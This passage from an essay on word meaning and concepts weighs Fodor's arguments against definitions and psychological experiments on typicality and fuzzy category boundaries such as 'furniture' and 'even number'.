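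So Fodor's three differences count against one particular paraphrase of "kill", but verbs may still have parts. Harley has doubts about "make dead" too. We can just about say "John opened the door, and it surprised us that it was", meaning open, but we can't say "Mary killed John, and it surprised us that he was", meaning dead. Harley concludes that the hidden state in "kill" is probably not exactly "dead". In an earlier teaching handout, *Fodor & decomposition*, Harley (2004) suspected that "kill", unlike "melt", contains no end state at all, and that Fodor was right about that verb.

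In the handout, Harley also discusses what she regards as Fodor's real worry. Linguists write the causal element as "CAUSE", but it does not behave like the English word "cause", so they need to explain what it does mean. The newer analysis gets more of the sentences right than "cause to die" did, but instead of words we already understand, it uses an element whose meaning nobody has stated exactly. Harley grants that her evidence does not settle the philosophical question. Linguists can use grammar to separate a root such as "open" from the causal element, just as they can separate "sheep" from a silent plural, but this does not show whether the root's meaning has parts.

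### The record of attempted definitions

Two verbs prove little about a whole vocabulary, but Fodor also makes a general case, which begins with the poor record of definitions. Philosophers tried for centuries to define "knowledge" and other words that mattered to them, and critics found counterexamples to nearly every proposal. In *Having Concepts*, Fodor says that Hume and everyone else "vastly overestimated the number of concepts that have parts". Even for the textbook example, "bachelor", he knows of no reason to think that the concept of being unmarried is part of the concept of a bachelor.

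The word "blue" suggests that the failure to find definitions is more than bad luck. *Against definitions* (Fodor, Garrett and colleagues, 1980) reviewed the arguments for definitions and added new experiments. Definitions were attractive partly because they explained why some inferences are certain, such as the inference from "bachelor" to "man". But the inference from "The sky is blue" to "The sky is coloured" is just as certain, and here no definition seems possible. If "blue" meant "coloured and F", F would have to be whatever makes a coloured thing blue, and the only candidate anyone can think of is being blue. If the certainty of this inference doesn't come from a definition, perhaps the certainty of the others doesn't either.

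In *In defense of definitions*, Pitt (1999) accepts that "blue" has no definition but denies that it therefore has no structure. Philosophers have long distinguished how a species falls under a genus from how a shade falls under colour. We can define a species by adding an attribute to the genus, but we can't define blue by adding something to colour. Pitt holds that the concept of blue still contains the concept of colour. He adds that definitional theorists never set out to explain every certain inference. For example, it follows from arithmetic that four is greater than three, and we don't need a definition of "four" to explain it.

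This is a fair answer to the argument about inference. Pitt separates two claims that Fodor tended to run together, that most words have no definitions and that most words have no internal structure. He defends internal structure but does not define "paint" or "kill". The important concession is that his distinction allows many words to have parts that don't add up to a definition.

The record therefore remains good evidence that definitions are rare, even though dictionaries seem to be full of them. A dictionary defines "to paint" as "to cover with paint", but an exploding vat can cover things with paint without painting them. The entry gives readers enough to find the right concept, perhaps by drawing on much that it leaves out.

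### The regress to undefined terms

A definition explains one word using other words. If "bachelor" means "unmarried man", then knowing which people are unmarried men tells us which are bachelors. We might define "unmarried man" in turn as "adult human male without a spouse", but eventually we must reach primitives, which are words or concepts that have no definitions and connect to the world in some other way. A theory of definitions is therefore incomplete until it identifies the primitives and explains how they get their reference.

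Empiricists long held that the primitives are sensory, which would explain how they connect to the world. John Locke wrote in 1689 that the mind receives simple ideas from the senses and from reflection on its own operations, and builds its other ideas from them. But Fodor and colleagues object that there are no convincing examples of definitions that reduce other words to a sensory vocabulary. To repair "cover with paint" as a definition of "paint", for example, we had to add agents and intentions, which have no characteristic look or sound.

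Pitt replies that sensory primitives were only one option. Empiricists chose them because of a theory of knowledge, not because they had found them by analysing concepts. Linguists who analyse words into parts now usually propose abstract primitives, such as event, thing, state and cause. Pitt adds that if it is hard to explain how a few primitives connect to the world, it must be harder for Fodor, who thinks that almost every word is primitive. If Fodor has an explanation that works for thousands of words, someone who believes in definitions can use the same explanation for a few dozen primitives.

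Pitt is right that the regress does not refute definitions, but it removes one of their main attractions, the prospect of building a large vocabulary from a small stock of concepts that we already understand. Nobody has produced a stock from which we can build even "paint", and until someone does, we have no reason to believe that the number of primitives is small.

### The experiment on "bachelor" and "unmarried"

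Even if nobody can state the definitions, people might still use them to understand words. If so, a word with a complicated definition should take more mental work than a word with a simple one. Janet Dean Fodor, Jerry Fodor and Merrill Garrett tested this in 1975, using the fact that negatives make sentences harder to understand.

In the task that Gonsalves (1990) describes in *The Representation of Word Meaning*, participants read a sentence stating that if practically all the men in a room are bachelors, then few of the men in the room have wives. Other versions replaced "bachelors" with "unmarried" or "not married". The experimenters measured how long participants took to judge whether the inference was correct. "Not married" has an explicit negative, and "unmarried" has one in its prefix. "Bachelor" has no visible negative, but it has a hidden one on the usual definition, "a man who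 is not married". The experimenters also tested verbs such as "doubt" and "deny", which are negative in a less obvious way.

Sentences with "not" were the hardest. Those with a negative prefix or a verb like "doubt" were easier, and those with words like "bachelor" were the easiest. The experimenters concluded that "bachelor" does not behave as though it contained a negative, and that people do not break it into a definition when they understand it.

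Gonsalves argues that a definitional theory can predict this order. On Katz's later theory, a meaning is a hierarchy that runs from the general to the specific. Gonsalves gives "married" five levels: we attribute something to the man, it is a property, the property is a state, the state is social, and it consists in having a spouse. "Not married" denies the whole hierarchy, so a reader must allow for a failure at any of the five levels. In "unmarried" the negative attaches lower down, at the state, which leaves three alternatives. In "bachelor" it attaches at the bottom, to having a wife, which leaves only one. More alternatives mean more work for the reader, so "not married" should be the hardest to process and "bachelor" the easiest.

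The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Gonsalves already knew the results when he drew these hierarchies, and he gives no independent reason for placing the negative at the state in "unmarried" but at the bottom in "bachelor". He has still shown that the experiment does not rule out every definitional theory.

A simpler reply to the 1975 result is that a fluent reader may store the meaning of a familiar word as a unit and break it into parts only when a problem requires it. We can read a sentence about bachelors without thinking about marriage, and still answer correctly when asked whether bachelors are married. The result counts against the idea that people consult a word's definition every time they understand it, but it doesn't show that they have no definition.

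### The experiment on "kill" and "hit"

In 1980, Fodor and colleagues published experiments on causative verbs such as "kill", which describe bringing about a change. If "John killed Mary" has the underlying form "John caused Mary to die", then Mary is the subject of a hidden verb "die", and John belongs to a different clause. "John hit Mary" has no hidden clause. The psychologist Willem Levelt had found that people's ratings of how closely two words in a sentence are related reflect the sentence's grammar. Fodor and colleagues therefore predicted that, if the definition were correct, people would rate "John" and "Mary" as less closely related in "John killed Mary" than in "John hit Mary".

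Fodor and colleagues first checked that the ratings were sensitive enough to detect a difference, since otherwise finding none would mean little. They tested sentences whose meanings differ in a similar way for other reasons, such as "John ate an apple" and "John wanted an apple". Eating relates John to a particular apple, but he can want an apple without wanting any particular one. The ratings differed for such pairs but not between causative verbs and ordinary ones, so they concluded that "kill" has no hidden clause.

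Pitt points out that, by the experimenters' own account, none of the sentences they used to check the method contained a word with a definition. The check therefore could not show that ratings are sensitive to structure inside a word. Causative verbs could not have been used for the check either, because whether they have such structure was the question. So we can't tell whether the ratings stayed the same because "kill" has no hidden clause or because ratings do not respond to hidden clauses.

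Gergely and Bever (1986), in *Related intuitions and the mental representation of causative verbs*, used three techniques and found that people's ratings do not depend on how far apart two words are in the structure of a sentence, at any level of analysis. According to Gonsalves, they had another explanation for one of the differences that both teams had found. People rate "the woman" and "the man" as more closely related in "The woman persuaded the man to leave" than in "The woman expected the man to leave". Gergely and Bever suggested that this is because a persuader changes the other person's intentions. If ratings rise when one person has a strong effect on another, killing should raise them too, and this could hide any fall due to a second clause.

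Other evidence favours the view that word meanings have structure. The psychologist Dedre Gentner read people sentences about a man who sold, gave or sent something to a woman, and later asked them to recall "woman" with "man" as the cue. If complicated meanings used up memory, people should have done best with "gave", but they did best with "sold". Selling involves two transfers, of goods and of money, so it connects buyer and seller twice. This suggests that people represent something of what selling consists of, though not necessarily a definition, since they might simply know a lot about sales.

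The 1980 experiments were not decisive. Their method could not detect hidden structure, so their null result is not evidence about whether that structure exists. But these criticisms had less influence than the original papers, and Pitt found in 1999 that most cognitive scientists still regarded the experiments as decisive.

### Concepts without parts

Fodor concluded from the failure of definitions that nearly every concept we express with a single word is an atom, with no internal structure. In his view, we build the concept of a brown cow from the concepts of brown and cow, but the concept of a cow has no parts. He also rejected the view that concepts are prototypes, arguing that prototypes do not combine in the way concepts must.

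An atomic concept can't get its content from parts, so Fodor needed another source. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor*, he held that a concept is a symbol in the mind, and that it is about dogs because there is a lawful connection between dogs and the occurrence of that symbol. One objection is that other things can cause the symbol too. A fox on a dark night may make me think "dog", yet my concept is still only about dogs. Fodor replied that the fox connection depends on the dog connection and not the other way round, which is why the concept is about dogs. Foxes would not make me think "dog" if dogs didn't, but dogs would still do so if I learned to recognise foxes.

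Fodor held that having the concept of a dog requires no particular piece of knowledge about dogs, such as that they bark, although people who knew nothing about dogs would not reliably think "dog" when they met one. The philosopher George Berkeley, for example, thought that chairs are mental, but it would be odd to conclude that he lacked the concept of a chair. If everything that a person believed about chairs were part of their concept, hardly any two people would share one. If only some of those beliefs were part of it, we would need a principle for choosing them, and Fodor agreed with the American philosopher W. V. Quine that nobody has one.

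This gives atomism a clear account of reference, which definitions were supposed to explain. A person who takes a bat for a bird is wrong because her concept is connected to birds, whatever she believes about them. Atomism has more trouble explaining inference, such as why we are certain that anyone John killed is dead if "kill" has no parts. In 1980 Fodor and colleagues proposed rules that link one word to another without breaking either into parts. Fodor later gave up these rules because he could see no difference between a mind with a rule that whales are mammals and a mind that simply believes it. His final view was that we believe very firmly that killing leads to death, and that our certainty needs no further explanation.

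Yorick Wilks, a computer scientist who worked on machine translation, thought that atomism left out too much. In *The “Fodor”-FODOR fallacy bites back*, he considers a dictionary whose entry for "dog" reads only "DOG", in capitals. A German who knew no English would learn nothing from it, but a translation of "a domestic canine animal" would help. Fodor could answer that he was not writing a dictionary, and that the symbol gets its meaning from its connection to dogs. That is a reasonable answer to the question of what makes a concept be about dogs. But to explain what a person understands by "dog" and how she uses the word in reasoning, the atomist has to appeal to her beliefs.

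### The price in innateness

Atomism makes it very hard to explain how anyone could learn a concept. Fodor assumed that people learn a concept by forming a hypothesis about what it applies to and testing it against experience. If the concept of a bachelor had parts, a child could guess that the word applies to unmarried adult men and look for confirmation. She would need the concepts of being unmarried, adult and male, but not yet the concept of a bachelor. She couldn't learn a concept without parts this way. The only correct hypothesis about red things is that they are red, and she must already have the concept of red to entertain it. Fodor concluded in 1975 that concepts without parts must be innate. Since he thought that almost all concepts expressed by single words lack parts, he had to say that people are born with almost all of them, including the concept of a doorknob.

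Rey (2018), in *Remembering Jerry Fodor and his work*, lists this "mad dog nativism" among Fodor's main proposals. Fodor allowed that experience plays a part, but he thought it triggers a concept that is already there, much as a particular sight may trigger an instinct in an animal, rather than supplying evidence for a hypothesis.

In a 1998 book, Fodor took up a puzzle about triggers. An instinct can have an arbitrary trigger, so why do people get the concept of a doorknob from experience of doorknobs? Stainton and Viger (2000), in their review of the book, ask why it doesn't come from experience of kosher dill pickles. If people learn concepts from evidence, this is easy to explain, because doorknobs are good evidence of what doorknobs are like. Fodor's answer was that being a doorknob is just being the kind of thing that minds like ours latch on to after meeting typical doorknobs. On this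 view, we may be born with a mechanism for acquiring concepts, and perhaps with no concepts at all.

That is much easier to believe than an innate concept of a doorknob, but it gives typical examples an important role. In his last account, in 2008, Fodor said that people first learn what typical members of a kind are like, by ordinary generalisation from experience, and that the brain then somehow takes them from there to the concept, a step he left to neurology. So a person needs to know what typical doorknobs are like to acquire the concept, though Fodor still denied that this knowledge is part of it.

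### Parts that do not make a definition

The linguist Ray Jackendoff accepted Fodor's reasoning that concepts without parts cannot be learned, but drew the opposite conclusion from it. People plainly learn thousands of concepts, so those concepts must have parts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that a child who learns a word builds its meaning from smaller pieces, the most basic of which come from the way the brain develops.

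But Jackendoff does not expect the pieces to form a definition. One of his examples is the verb "climb", which usually involves both moving upwards and clambering with the limbs, though neither is necessary. A man can climb down a ladder, and a snake can climb a tree without limbs to clamber with. Yet it sounds wrong to say that a snake climbed down a tree, because neither condition holds. The meaning of "climb" seems to have two parts, and an action can qualify with only one of them. A strict definitional theorist would not accept "upwards or clambering" as a single condition, but the word plainly has more structure than an atom would.

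Pitt adds a more general reason to believe that concepts have structure. Competent speakers recognise that "father" means the same as "male parent" and that "male father" is repetitive. If the concept of a father contains the concept of being male, that explains both facts. An atomist has to treat each as a separate fact about English or as a belief that everyone happens to hold. The argument is good where it applies, but it applies best to words for family relations, which are among the few everyday words that seem to have definitions. No phrase repeats part of the meaning of "paint" as obviously as "male father" does for "father".

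Jackendoff and Pitt give good reason to doubt Fodor's theory that concepts are atoms. But the structure they find often doesn't provide necessary and sufficient conditions, so they don't restore the definitional theory. Fodor could therefore be wrong about atoms even if he was right that most words have no definitions.

Fodor's case for that negative claim rests mainly on the failure of people who looked for definitions, since the regress and the experiments proved much less than he hoped. Repeated failure is stronger evidence for "paint" than for a word like "knowledge", because "paint" seemed so easy to define, but it is not proof. Kiparsky improved on "cover with paint" by thinking about verbs in general, which nobody making the earlier repairs had done, and somebody may improve on his rule. Fodor was suitably cautious about "bachelor", writing that he knew of no reason to think that the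 concept has parts and of no reason to deny that it is primitive.

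## "Furniture": experiments on graded categories

Wittgenstein and Fodor tested definitions against examples they judged themselves. In the 1970s, psychologists began collecting judgments from large numbers of other people. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, took their title and hypothesis from Wittgenstein's remarks on games. They wanted to know whether the members of ordinary categories such as furniture all have something in common or only have overlapping similarities. They also wanted to explain typicality, which is how good an example of a category people consider an item to be. Most people think a chair is a better example of furniture than a radio. The definitional theory does not explain why, since on that theory an item either meets the definition of furniture or doesn't.

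### Twenty items of furniture

Rosch and Mervis chose six categories: furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. For each, they picked 20 items that ranged from very good examples to very poor ones. Other students had already rated, on a seven-point scale, how well each item fitted their idea or image of the category. The furniture list began with chair, sofa and table and ended with closet, vase and telephone.

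In the first experiment, 400 psychology students each received six items, one from each category, and had a minute and a half to write down the attributes of each. The instructions used bicycles as an example, with answers such as "two wheels" and "you ride on them". Each of the 120 items went to 20 students.

Rosch and Mervis then listed which items in a category had which attributes. Two judges removed attributes that were obviously false. If students had listed an attribute for one item and it was obviously true of another, the judges credited the second item with it too, so that a sofa would not lack an attribute just because nobody had thought to write it down. The judges could not add attributes that no student had listed.

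Four of the six categories had only one attribute that was true of all 20 items, and the other two had none. Three of those four attributes were also true of many things outside the category. We can eat any fruit, for example, but we can also eat bread. Most of the attributes that items shared were true of only some members of the category, as Wittgenstein had said of games.

A definitional theorist has two good replies. The first is that some of the items don't belong. The vehicles included an elevator, and the weapons included words and a foot. If a telephone is not furniture, it doesn't need to have the attributes common to all furniture. The second reply, from Mandelbaum, is that a common attribute may be hard to see. Students who have 90 seconds to describe a rug will probably write that it is flat and lies on the floor, and may not mention any purpose it shares with a desk. Rosch and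 Mervis accept that an "ingenious philosopher or psychologist" can always invent a definition. Their result shows that people do not readily think of attributes common to all furniture, which is weaker than showing that there are none.

### The family resemblance score

The main aim of the experiment was to explain typicality. Rosch and Mervis predicted that an item would be typical to the extent that it shared attributes with other members of its category. To measure this, they gave each attribute a weight equal to the number of items in the category that had it. An item's family resemblance score is the sum of the weights of its attributes:

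$$F(x) = \sum_{a \in A(x)} n_a$$

Here $A(x)$ is the set of attributes that item $x$ has, and $n_a$ is the number of items in the category that have attribute $a$. An invented category of four items shows how this works.

| Attribute | Chair | Table | Sofa | Lamp | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has legs | yes | yes | yes | | 3 |
| Has wooden parts | yes | yes | | yes | 3 |
| You sit on it | yes | | yes | | 2 |
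| You eat at it | | yes | | | 1 |
| Is padded | | | yes | | 1 |
| Gives light | | | | yes | 1 |
| Has a plug | | | | yes | 1 |
| **Score** | **8** | **7** | **6** | **5** | |

Each item has three attributes, and no attribute is common to all four items. The chair scores 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 because each attribute we listed for it is shared with at least one other item. The lamp scores 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 because two of its attributes belong to no other item.

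In this score, an attribute's weight rises as much when it spreads from one item to two as when it spreads from 18 to 19. Rosch and Mervis doubted that these steps should count equally, so they also calculated a version that uses the natural logarithm of each weight. An attribute that belongs to only one item then adds nothing, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. The invented items score about 2.9, 2.2, 1.8 and 1.1, in the same order as before.

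Rosch and Mervis ranked the 20 items in each category by score and by typicality, and compared the two rankings. The correlation between two rankings is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. If people ranked the four invented items in the same order as the scores, except with the sofa above the table, the correlation would be 0.8. In the real categories it was between 0.84 and 0.94, and the logarithmic version of the score gave almost the same results.

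| Category | Correlation of score with typicality | Attributes common to the five most typical items | Attributes common to the five least typical items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 0.88 | 13 | 2 |
| Vehicles | 0.92 | 36 | 2 |
| Fruit | 0.85 | 16 | 0 |
| Weapons | 0.94 | 9 | 0 |
| Vegetables | 0.84 | 3 | 0 |
| Clothing | 0.91 | 21 | 0 |

The last two columns may explain why definitions seem so plausible. When Rosch and Mervis described their results, people often insisted that all furniture must have many attributes in common, even though they could not name one without a counterexample. Chairs, sofas and tables do have a lot in common, so if those are what "furniture" brings to mind, we may assume that all furniture does. Rosch and Mervis call this an illusion. A definition of furniture must also cover bookcases and lamps, even if a definitional theorist excludes the vase and telephone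 and treats the top five items as the real furniture.

### Resemblance to things outside the category

Rosch and Mervis partly answered the objection that resemblance alone cannot limit a concept by also measuring how much an item resembles things in neighbouring categories. They showed students pictures of 15 chairs and 15 cars and counted how many of each chair's attributes also applied to sofas, stools and cushions, and how many of each car's also applied to trucks, buses and motorcycles. The more attributes an item shared with these neighbours, the less typical people found it. The correlation was −0.67 for chairs and −0.86 for cars.

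This limits resemblance somewhat, since a cloud may look a little like a chair but looks much more like other clouds. Manser's objection still stands, however, because Rosch and Mervis began with lists of things that people already call furniture or chairs. Their score measures how central an item is within a category, and they present it as describing how categories are organised, not how people decide what belongs.

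### Categories made of letters

The correlations also leave open whether shared attributes make an item typical. English speakers have known about chairs since childhood, and something else, such as familiarity, might explain both chairs' high scores and their high ratings. Rosch and Mervis therefore invented new categories, so that they could choose which items shared attributes and test the effect on typicality.

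Each category consisted of six strings of five letters or digits. One category contained JXPHM, XPHMQ, PHMQB, HMQBL, MQBLF and QBLFS. No letter occurs in all six strings, and each string shares four letters with the next. Counted in the same way as before, the two strings in the middle of this series score 21, those next to them 19 and those at the ends 15. (Students saw the letters of each string in a scrambled order, so the pattern was not obvious.)

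Thirty students each learned to tell two such categories apart by pressing one of two keys and hearing whether they were right. For categories like the one above, they made an average of 2.8 errors on the strings with the highest scores and 5.5 on those with the lowest. Once they had learned the categories, they still recognised the high-scoring strings faster, in 560 milliseconds rather than 692. Afterwards they ranked these strings as better examples. Other students learned categories in which every string had the same score, and showed none of these differences.

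A second experiment, with 20 new students, tested the effect of overlap with another category. Rosch and Mervis took the categories whose strings all had equal scores within their category and paired each with a new category that contained some of the same letters. Students made 7.1 errors on the strings that shared the fewest letters with the new category and 12.6 on those that shared the most. They also ranked the strings with the least overlap as the most typical.

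These experiments show that shared attributes can by themselves make an item easier to learn and more typical, and that people can learn a category with no attribute that all its members share. Rosch and Mervis built the strings to have this structure, so the experiments do not show that furniture is such a category.

Every string belonged fully to its category, because Rosch and Mervis had put it there, but students still thought that some strings were better examples than others. So differences in typicality do not imply that some items belong to a category only partly, or that its boundary is unclear. To find out about boundaries, psychologists had to ask people which items belong to a category.

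### Disagreement about bookends

McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 Princeton University students the same 540 yes-or-no questions twice, some weeks apart. The questions had the form "Is an apple a fruit?" Another 24 students rated the typicality of each item on a ten-point scale.

The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, and they gave the same answers the second time. They disagreed about borderline items, such as bookends, and many of them changed their minds between the sessions. According to *5.2 Nature of Categories*, a textbook chapter, students reversed up to 22 per cent of their answers on these items. Someone who tossed a coin each time would reverse half of them, so the students leaned one way or the other on most of these questions.

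Students often disagreed. The psychologist James Hampton later analysed 482 of the pairs. About 120 received a yes at least 95 per cent of the time, about 40 hardly ever did, and the other 324, or two thirds, fell in between. This shows that it is easy to find items on which competent speakers disagree. It does not measure how often we meet borderline cases in everyday life, because the lists contained many more doubtful items than an ordinary conversation would.

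The reversals are better evidence of a blurred boundary than the disagreements. If you say that bookends are furniture and I say they are not, we may have different concepts, each with a sharp boundary. But a difference between our concepts cannot explain why I gave a different answer last month, unless mine has changed since. I am also unlikely to have learned anything new about something as familiar as bookends.

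If a machine feature were labeled "furniture", someone checking whether texts about bookends fit the label might give different answers in different weeks. The resulting errors in the score would come from the word "furniture" and would occur even if the label were perfectly accurate.

### Typicality and the probability of a yes

McCloskey and Glucksberg's results suggest a simple account of how people decide what belongs in a category. People might compare an item with a prototype and say yes if the two are similar enough. The prototype is a summary of the attributes that are common and distinctive in the category. Typicality ratings would measure the same similarity. If so, the more typical an item is, the more people should say that it belongs.

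Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, tested this prediction on the Princeton data. He first adjusted the typicality ratings, because some lists contained more true members than others and this affected how people used the scale. He then fitted an S-shaped curve to the answers:

$$z = -2.91 + 0.57\,t$$

Here $t$ is an item's adjusted typicality, and $z$ is a position on a standard bell curve. The area under the curve to the left of $z$ is the predicted proportion of yes answers. An item with a typicality of 8 has $z = 1.65$, so about 95 per cent of answers should be yes. At 5 the prediction is about 48 per cent, and at 3 it is about 12 per cent.

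We would expect a curve of this shape if each person says yes to anything whose similarity to the prototype exceeds some cutoff, and the cutoff varies between people and from day to day.

The curve fitted well, with a correlation of 0.93 between the predicted and actual proportions, so typicality alone accounted for 86 per cent of the variation between items. Any theory does better when the test includes easy items, such as whether a car is an animal, so Hampton repeated the comparison with only the 324 disputed items. The correlation was still 0.85. Even birds, which psychologists had often cited as a category with a clear definition, followed the curve. The category had few borderline cases, but it also had few items of middling typicality.

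Thirty-six items were a long way from the curve. Whales, porpoises and seals received fewer yes answers as fish than their typicality predicted, and tomatoes and olives received more as fruit. Hampton thought of several explanations and asked 20 students at the University of Chicago to judge the items again in ways that would test them:

- People give unfamiliar things low typicality ratings but may still accept that they belong. The lamprey, for example, got more yes answers as a fish than its typicality predicted.
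- Some things have a strong association with a category without being the right sort of thing to belong to it. Orange juice makes us think of fruit, and fever of disease.
- An item may look right but fail a more technical test, as a whale does, or look wrong and pass it, as a tomato does.
- An item may fit better into another category. A refrigerator is perhaps an appliance first and furniture second. This explanation made no difference overall, but it did help with artefacts.

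The whale is the most important of these for the dispute about definitions, because it suggests that people use a rule to decide what is a fish but go by appearance when they judge what is typical of one. The psychologist Lance Rips had argued in 1989 that categories do not depend on similarity. He asked people to imagine, for example, a round object halfway in size between the largest American quarter and the smallest pizza. Over a series of such questions, people judged the object more similar to the thing of fixed size, such as the quarter, in 69 per cent of answers, but put it in the more variable category, such as pizza, in 63 per cent.

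Hampton replies that we should expect this result if different concepts have different cutoffs, since an object must be very like a typical quarter to be a quarter, while a pizza can differ a lot from a typical pizza. For the whale, he suggests that people weight attributes differently in the two tasks. We do not usually ask how typical something is of a category it doesn't belong to. If someone asked how typical Sydney is as an American city, we would probably compare its streets and buildings with those of Chicago and ignore that it is in Australia. Similarly, when people rate how typical a whale is as a fish, they may ignore the attributes that show it isn't one. Hampton admits that this is speculation. Rips objected that the similarity theory can fit any result if we can choose new weights for each task, which seems a fair complaint until someone can predict the weights in advance.

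The results for fish are also a problem for the rule theory. Hampton had let the Chicago students answer that an item was "only technically" a member, or "technically" not one. If they all knew the same rule, no item should have received both answers. But students often split between the two on the same item, including sharks, stingrays and seahorses. They seem to have thought that there was a technical answer without agreeing on what it was. In an earlier experiment, Hampton told people about an animal that was born to two zebras but looked and behaved just like a horse after a special diet. Only a third said that it was really a zebra, though most people would say that an animal belongs to the same species as its parents.

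### Changes between contexts and people

A prototype may not be fixed either. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou argued in 1987 that people have no single stable order of typicality for a category. American students judged robins to be more typical birds than swans from an American point of view, but reversed the order when they imagined a Chinese point of view. Barsalou concluded that people put a concept together for the occasion from what they know, rather than simply retrieving the same one each time.

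A few words of context can have a similar effect. Emilie Roth and Edward Shoben timed people as they read the sentence "Mary was very fond of ducks." People read it faster if the previous sentence had mentioned a bird swimming than if it had said only that someone watched the bird all day. They read it more slowly if the bird had been on a telephone wire. People read sentences about typical birds faster than sentences about less typical ones only when the context was neutral.

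These experiments show that the best example of a bird depends on the situation, but not that the boundary of the concept moves, because robins, swans and ducks are birds in every one of these contexts. In 1996, Hampton and Danièle Dubois tested whether people hesitate over things like bookends because the question "Is it furniture?" has no context. They gave some people a detailed scenario before asking them to classify borderline items. These people disagreed with one another, and changed their own answers, about as much as people who had no scenario. This result is a problem for the view that purpose can make a blurred concept precise, though a scenario may give people a purpose without giving them an explicit rule like the one Manser's puritan lawmakers would have written down.

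People also differ from one another in lasting ways. Hampton and Passanisi asked people on two occasions to rate how typical items were of common categories and how important attributes were. On both tasks, people's answers were closer to their own earlier answers than to other people's. So Barsalou was right that people do not all share one order of typicality, but each person's judgments are partly stable over time.

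Even if one person's answers vary less than a group's, we still need to explain why they vary at all. Someone might count only strenuous activities as sports but be unsure how strenuous an activity must be. Or she might be unsure whether a sport must be strenuous or must have rules. Hiking is strenuous but has few rules, and darts has rules but isn't strenuous, so she might accept hiking one week and darts the next. Philosophers call the first kind of uncertainty degree vagueness and the second criterial vagueness.

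*Revealing criterial vagueness in inconsistencies* (2019) reports an experiment on whether people change the criteria they use to judge what belongs in a category. Sixty students made the same 132 judgments in two sessions and often contradicted themselves. The categories included sports and fish, as well as improvised ones such as things to rescue from a burning house. A statistical model sorted the sets of answers into groups that seemed to follow the same criteria. Several of the contradictions came from students who had moved from one group to another between sessions, which suggests that they had changed their criteria and not just how strictly they applied them.

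Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tried to count how many versions of a common concept exist in a population. They asked people how similar various animals were and what attributes each had, and asked the same about politicians. They grouped people with similar answers, then estimated how many groups their sample had missed, with a method ecologists use to estimate the number of species in an area from the ones they have caught. They concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty versions. People were mostly unaware of this and overestimated how many others would agree with them.

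The number depends on what we count as a different version of a concept. Two people can disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale and still agree about which birds are penguins. Fodor would say that they have the same concept but different beliefs about penguins. Marti and colleagues' result is therefore strong evidence that people associate different things with the same word, but weaker evidence that they apply the word to different things. McCloskey and Glucksberg's experiment does provide evidence that they apply it differently, because the students disagreed about which things belong in a category.

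### Definitions that could survive these results

None of these experiments rules out a vague definition. Furniture might be defined, for example, as any movable object whose main purpose is to make a room suitable for living or working in. This definition may be wrong, but the doubts about bookends aren't evidence against it, because it is unclear whether that is the main purpose of bookends. The definition could also predict a gradual change from no to yes, because objects can serve this purpose to a greater or lesser extent. The results do count against the requirement that a definition should settle every case. A definition of "furniture" that gave a definite answer for bookends would be more precise than the concept that McCloskey and Glucksberg's students were using.

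A definitional theorist could also say that a precise definition exists and that people don't know it or apply it badly. This is reasonable for fish, because many people accept that biologists know more than they do about whether a whale is a fish, and would change their answer if a biologist corrected them. It is less plausible for furniture, because no science studies what furniture really is, and a student who hesitates over whether bookends are furniture can already know everything relevant about them.

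Even for fish, this reply means giving up the idea that one definition explains both how people sort things and whether they are right. In Hampton's data, similarity to a prototype predicts how people sort things, and a biologist's definition can at most explain why some of their answers are mistakes. We cannot tell from the experiments whether the prototype is the concept itself or only a guide people use to apply it. A person could judge by resemblance whether something is a fish and still believe that being a fish depends on something else.

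## "Odd number" and "pet fish": what graded judgments do not show

Even if people sort things by how similar they are to a prototype, two examples make it hard to accept that the prototype is the concept and replaces the definition. People think that some odd numbers are better examples than others, although "odd number" has a definition that most of them learned at school. A goldfish is an excellent pet fish, although it is a poor example of a pet and of a fish.

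### Better and worse even numbers

In 1973 Eleanor Rosch asked people to rate how good an example of a fruit various fruits were, from 1 (best) to 7 (worst). Apples got 1.3, figs 4.7 and olives 6.2. Psychologists often took graded ratings like these as a sign that a category is based on family resemblance. In *What some concepts might not be* (1983), Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman repeated the experiment with four everyday categories (sport, vehicle, fruit and vegetable) and four that have well-known definitions (odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure).

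In all eight categories, people rated some members as better examples than others. Laurence and Margolis report that people rated 8 as a better even number than 34. But a whole number is even if two divides it exactly, so 34 is just as even as 8. The ratings therefore don't measure how well an item meets a definition.

A second experiment copied another of Rosch's tasks and measured how long people took to confirm that an item belongs to a category. People are quicker to agree that an orange is a fruit than that a fig is. The pattern was the same for the defined categories, where people were quicker to confirm that 8 is an even number than that 34 is.

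To test whether people believe that some numbers really are more even than others, Armstrong and colleagues ran a third experiment. They asked new participants whether membership in each category is a matter of degree, then gave them the rating task. Everyone said that a number is either even or not, and many said the same about being a fruit. The participants still tended to rate 8 as a better even number than 34.

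As the strings of letters had already suggested, graded typicality therefore does not show that membership comes in degrees. It also does not show that a concept lacks a definition, because these people knew the definition of an even number and still rated some even numbers as better examples than others.

Armstrong and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that a task that gives the same kind of result for fruit and plane geometry figures cannot reveal how concepts are structured. Laurence and Margolis think this goes too far. People may have a prototype of an even number in addition to the definition, and the ratings may reveal that prototype. Its attributes, which might include being small and familiar, would be the usual signs of an even number, but people would not have to think that these attributes make a number even.

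This weakens part of the case against a definition of furniture. Rosch and Mervis showed that typicality goes with shared attributes, but a category with a definition could show the same pattern. The evidence about bookends is different, because McCloskey and Glucksberg asked people which things are furniture, not how typical they are. Dividing 34 by two settles whether it is even, but no comparable test would settle whether bookends are furniture. The definitional theory also gets little support from the finding that many people considered being a fruit all or nothing. People can believe that a category has a sharp boundary without agreeing where it is, as Hampton's students did with fish.

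The same caution applies to machine features. If a feature labeled "even number" took higher values on 8 than on 34, that alone would not show that the label is wrong or needs to be vaguer.

### A core and a quick test

Armstrong and colleagues thought a two-part theory could explain their results. On this theory, a concept has a core, which determines its members, and an identification procedure, which people use to recognise those members quickly. The core of "grandmother" is being the mother of a parent. To identify a grandmother quickly, people look for grey hair, glasses and a fondness for baking. They would miss Tina Turner, one of Laurence and Margolis's examples, but would get the right answer if they knew about her grandchildren and had a moment to think.

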